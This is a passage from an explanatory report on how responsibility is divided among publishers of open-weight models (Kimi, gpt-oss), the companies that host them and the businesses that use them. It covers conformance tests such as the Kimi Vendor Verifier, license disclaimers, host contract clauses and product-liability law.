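| Florida | Each generally pays only its own share | $120,000 |

In California and Florida, a business that is sued can also assign fault to a company the user didn't sue. A user who doesn't sue a solvent host could therefore lose part of the compensation.

These figures assume that the jury doesn't blame the user for cooking a recipe that listed peanuts. In California, a user who was 20% at fault would lose 20% of the compensation. In Texas and Florida, a user who was more than 50% at fault would generally get nothing, and in Maryland or Virginia almost any carelessness by the user can defeat a negligence claim. In British Columbia, the companies are normally each liable for the whole sum, but if the user was partly to blame, the compensation is reduced and each company pays only its own share.

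## What open-weight publishers and contracts can settle in advance

Much of the argument in the cooking case would be about facts that could have been written down before the accident, such as how the developer meant its model to run and what the host had promised the business. A developer that publishes open weights can't supervise the hosts that download them or take the files back, but it can tell hosts how to run the model and give them a way to check that they are running it correctly. The host and the business can settle most of the rest by contract. An injured person can still sue, but these steps make it much easier to work out which company should pay.

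### What a publisher can reasonably supply

It seems fair to ask a publisher for things that only it knows, and for work that it can do once so that every host doesn't have to repeat it. By that standard, a release should include:

- a hash of each weight file, so that a host can check which files it loaded;
- a chat template tested on the main inference engines, with sample conversations and the exact tokens they should produce;
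- the precision, context limit and sampling settings the publisher used to measure its own results;
- a recipe for a working server, including the engine version and launch settings;
- a list of the safeguards in the publisher's own product that aren't in the weights;
- a test that hosts and customers can run, with the publisher's scores for comparison.

Checking a provider against the sample conversations would take little computing and give an unusually decisive result. A model's replies vary between runs, so testing them takes statistics, but ordinary code turns a conversation into tokens and should give the same result every time. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, by the hosting company Baseten, attributes most quality problems to this kind of code around the model rather than to quantization. That fits the Kimi K2 case, where a token comparison could have exposed both prompt faults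 without a GPU. Baseten's account concerns answer quality, though, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which quantization weakened refusals.

Safeguards outside the weights are harder to hand over. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. It adds that OpenAI can't revoke access after the weights are released. Although a publisher can't make a host run a filter, it can make sure that nobody omits one by accident.

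### What gpt-oss and the Kimi models came with

Recent releases have included more of this material, although none of it guaranteed a smooth start.

| | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Template shipped with the weights | "Harmony" format, with open-source code | Support built into vLLM before the weights came out |
| Precision of the published weights | 8 bits | About 4 bits for most weights | About 4 bits |
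| Help with deployment | Guides to deployment and tool calls | Reference code, mostly not for production use | Software images and tested recipes planned for release day |
| Test for hosts | Came later | Tool-calling test and benchmarks | Kimi Vendor Verifier, available before release |

The details matter because good practice for one model can break another. In its model card, OpenAI tells hosts to remove the reasoning from earlier gpt-oss replies, but Moonshot checks that customers using Kimi in thinking mode send its earlier reasoning back. A host that applied either company's rule to the other's model would cause a serving fault while following official advice.

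The correct numerical precision for serving a model also depends on the release. OpenAI did the later stages of gpt-oss's training with most of the weights already in a 4-bit format, so a host that serves them in that format is following the specification. A host that used the same format for a model published in 16 bits could be departing from that model's specification.

Shortly after the gpt-oss release, Artificial Analysis ran the larger model on a math competition at 11 hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that most scored 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7%. Azure had been running an old version of the vLLM inference engine that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. After Azure updated the engine, it matched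 the leaders with the same weights. A recipe that named a minimum engine version might have prevented the problem.

OpenAI's own material may have had faults too. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, described places where the template OpenAI shipped seemed to differ from its published format. The hosting company Fireworks AI claimed that OpenAI had underreported the model's tool-calling scores by 5% to 10%, possibly because of bugs that Fireworks had since fixed. Fireworks was advertising its own service, and it acknowledged that differences in the test setup might explain the gap. If bugs did lower OpenAI's scores, a host could have matched those scores and still had the bugs.

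A conformance test can be small enough to run on a laptop. Willison (2025), in *TIL*, ran one of OpenAI's published benchmarks, which asks 30 math questions eight times each, on a laptop in about three and a half hours, using the smaller gpt-oss model at low effort. He first had to raise the default context limit, which a less careful tester might have missed.

Moonshot tried to find such problems before publishing Kimi K3's weights. It announced the model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. vLLM's developers proposed the gap so that they could test a finished model instead of chasing last-minute changes (vLLM, 2026). During those 11 days, hosts approved by both Moonshot and vLLM's developers tried the software. The delay is a sensible way to catch template and engine bugs, but it also made Moonshot the only seller until the weights came out and gave the approved hosts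 a head start over smaller ones.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI built the Kimi Vendor Verifier because people were blaming its model for hosts' mistakes. After it released an earlier model, K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. The company then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in its own service's thinking mode. It later found large gaps between its service and other hosts that these settings didn't explain, and released the verifier alongside the K2.6 model.

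The verifier has six checks:

| Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Pre-Verification | A service that doesn't enforce the required settings; a host must pass this before the rest |
| OCRBench | A broken image pipeline, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Mistakes in preparing different kinds of images |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization damage that appear only in long replies |
| K2VV ToolCall | Calling tools at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
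| SWE-Bench | Faults in complete coding tasks; Moonshot hasn't published this check because it needs a special test environment |

Running everything in sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is a small expense for a company hosting a model of this size. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models so they can find faults before customers do. Baseten passed the verifier early in its work on K3, then reran it after later changes to check that speeding up the service hadn't made it less accurate. Rerunning the verifier is at least as important as passing it once, because a host can break a working service with one update.

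Moonshot has also promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results. The company sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the baseline, so it gains when other hosts look bad. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot's newsletter about an earlier version of the test, promoted the company's own service for its advantage in tool calling. Publishing most of the checks reduces the concern about bias, because a host can rerun them and dispute its score.

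The verifier would still miss rare faults. It runs the 30 AIME questions 32 times each, for 960 replies. A bug that affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, would affect about eight of them. Even if all eight were wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points, which could easily happen by chance.

A bigger limitation is that none of the six checks measures safety. Kadadekar found nine compressed models whose text quality held up while their refusals fell sharply, and a model like that might pass. The shared tests from Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications, cover chat, images, structured output and tool calls, but not safety. This omission could matter in practice, because the blogger ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that security test results for the smaller gpt-oss model sometimes differed by 10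 percentage points or more between setups.

Moonshot could fix much of this with a seventh check. It could publish a few hundred harmful requests, similar harmless ones, and its own refusal rate for each group. A few long conversations that open with an important fact, such as an allergy, would test for silent truncation.

### What the licenses disclaim

The open-source licenses MIT and Apache 2.0 both provide software "as is", without a warranty. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss, requires anyone who redistributes modified files to mark them as modified. A host that sells only the model's outputs doesn't redistribute the files, so the license allows it to quantize gpt-oss further without telling its customers.

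Moonshot's licenses have become stricter. Kimi K2 used the MIT license with an added rule that very large products must display the model's name. The license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires a host to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

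The K3 license also extends the "as is" disclaimer to the model's outputs and excludes all of Moonshot's liability. A host that loses money because of a broken template would therefore struggle to recover the loss from Moonshot, unless their separate agreement allows it. The disclaimer can't block an injured person's claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

The license's disclaimer may not bind the cooking business either. If the business rents K3 through a host, it never downloads the model and might never accept the license. Whether the disclaimer still applies would depend on the host's contract with the business and on national law.

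### What hosts promise

A business can buy K3 through Microsoft's Foundry platform. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles matters such as billing and identity, while Fireworks supplies the inference engine and computing capacity. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product", states that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems, and makes customers responsible for deciding whether that meets their compliance needs, so a buyer should not assume that Microsoft's usual terms cover the whole service. The buyer should also find out before an incident which of the two companies holds the logs.

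Together AI (2026) offers a 99% uptime guarantee on reserved capacity for open models. That allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month, but it doesn't cover wrong answers. The host in the cooking case would have met this guarantee, because it was online the whole time. Together also describes its K3 service as "validated by Moonshot", which is encouraging but much vaguer than a promise to use a particular precision or context limit.

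Cloud contracts also commonly cap the host's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Their indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) often cover only copyright and similar claims. If the cooking business paid its host €500 a month, the cap would be €6,000. If it had paid a €60,000 award to an injured user and the cap applied to its claim against the host, it would bear at least €54,000 itself, however strong its evidence.

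### Cursor, Kimi K2.5 and Fireworks

Terms can also fail to reach the people who use a model. On March 19, 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer discovered this from responses sent by Cursor's servers. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor confirmed this and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, described an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks.

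In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked why the company hadn't displayed the Kimi name as the license required. It isn't clear that Cursor broke the license, because the naming rule applies only above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and the partnership may have had its own terms.

Yuskeselieva (2026) argues in *Beyond the source code* that the episode reflects how hosted models work. Downloaded software normally comes with its license, but a hosted model's license stays with the host, and customers see it only if they look for it. Yuskeselieva cites an audit in which 95.8% of models labeled as permissively licensed on Hugging Face lacked the required license text. Only 5.75% of applications preserved a compliant notice from the model they used.

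Safety information can disappear in the same way. OpenAI states in its model card that gpt-oss isn't intended for diagnosing or treating disease. A clinic that buys an app built on a hosted copy might never see that warning.

The missing name also matters to an investigator, because comparing Composer 2 with plain K2.5 could show whether a fault came from Moonshot's training or Cursor's. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the European Commission's one-third indicator. Cursor would then probably count as a model provider under the AI Act, and plain K2.5 would no longer be a proper reference deployment for Composer 2.

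Moonshot's newer license may not make models easier to identify. Products that use K3 through Moonshot or a "certified inference partner" don't have to display the model's name, however large they are. Together AI advertises that customers who fine-tune Kimi models can remove the attribution.

### Clauses a deployer should ask for

A deployer can fill many of these gaps in its contract with the host.

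| Clause | What the host should agree to |
|---|---|
| Identity and settings | Serve weights with a stated hash, precision, template and context limit; return an error if a conversation is too long |
| Change notices | Give written notice before changing any of these, with time to test |
| Version pinning | Keep the tested version available for a fixed period, with no switch to another model or host |
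| Log retention | Keep the exact tokens, settings and random seed for a fixed period, and longer after an incident |
| Cooperation | Preserve the faulty software, rerun the request and answer the authorities' questions |
| Recourse | Pay for injuries caused by undisclosed changes, without the ordinary liability cap |

Pinning has to cover the route as well as the model, because a gateway like the one described in Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* can switch K3 requests to a host the business never tested.

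Log retention conflicts with the "zero data retention" that Vercel and Together advertise. As one compromise, the host can return the token sequence and settings with each reply so that the deployer can store them. This preserves the evidence without the host keeping any conversations.

A small business may lack the bargaining power to get any of this. It can still choose a host that publishes its settings, keep its own logs and regularly rerun a fixed set of tests. A company with a high-risk system is in a stronger position, because Article 25 of the AI Act will require a written agreement with its suppliers.

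None of these clauses binds an injured person, who didn't sign the contract. A cap or indemnity changes only how the companies divide the cost, and an indemnity from a bankrupt host is worth very little. In the United States, courts sometimes enforce a business's own terms that limit its users' rights, for example by requiring arbitration.

The European Union doesn't let companies limit their product liability this way, but it does let a small software company's customer agree not to seek recourse from the company if its software causes harm. A startup host could therefore ask the cooking business to give up its claim in advance. If the business agreed, it would bear the whole cost of the host's mistake.

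### Whether certifying hosts makes a publisher liable

A publisher's lawyers might advise against testing hosts. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer is responsible for a defective component or connected service that it "authorises or consents to". If Moonshot certifies a host, an injured person could argue that the hosting is within Moonshot's control and that Moonshot should pay for harm caused by the host's bugs.

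Under Recital 18 of the Directive, merely "recommending certain brands" doesn't count as consent, which partly answers the question for Moonshot. A list of hosts that passed a public test looks like a recommendation. A certification scheme goes further than that, especially if the license gives certified hosts' customers special treatment.

Moonshot could better argue that the rule covers only services connected to the manufacturer's own product. A host runs the weights inside its service, so the model is more naturally treated as a component of the service than the other way around. Refusing to certify hosts wouldn't help Moonshot much, because its license already requires large hosts to sign an agreement, which an injured person could cite as authorization.

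The rule about displaying the model's name could be riskier. Under recital 36, a company that authorizes others to put its name on a product can count as the manufacturer, because it seems to be taking responsibility. The K3 license requires some large products to display "Kimi K3" prominently, but it doesn't require any other wording. Moonshot could reduce the risk by specifying a line such as "uses the Kimi K3 model", which probably wouldn't suggest that Moonshot made the whole app.

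Under American law, if a publisher carelessly certified a broken service, a business that relied on the certificate could argue that the publisher is liable for negligent misrepresentation. In 1969, a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes bring such a claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The court rejected the shopper's strict liability claim.

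These risks seem manageable if the certificate is narrow. It should list the service, model version, date and tests, and state that the tests didn't cover safety. A general endorsement of a host's quality encourages people to rely on it more than six checks can justify.

### How much responsibility publishers should take

There is a strong case for leaving most duties with the hosts, who choose the settings, hold the logs, collect the fees and can fix a fault the same day. A publisher may not know that a particular host exists. If it had to pay for every host's mistakes, it might publish fewer models or allow only a few large companies to run them. Hosts would also have less reason to test their own work.

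But a mistake in the release can affect every host at once, and the publisher can usually fix it most easily. Kimi K2's template needed corrections from Moonshot that a small host might never have worked out. Publishers are also gaining control over who may run their models, which weakens their excuse that they can't control how hosts run them. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell K3, for example, so Moonshot could require them to pass the verifier after every major update and report their settings to customers.

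A reasonable division would make the publisher responsible for its instructions and the host responsible for departing from them. The publisher should bear most of the responsibility if a host followed the instructions exactly, passed the tests and still served a broken template that came with the weights, but the host should if it shortened the context limit without telling anyone. Cases involving a new engine version that the instructions don't cover would be harder. The host chose to install the new version, so it should rerun the tests first, but the publisher has to keep those tests working for as long as it encourages people to use the model.
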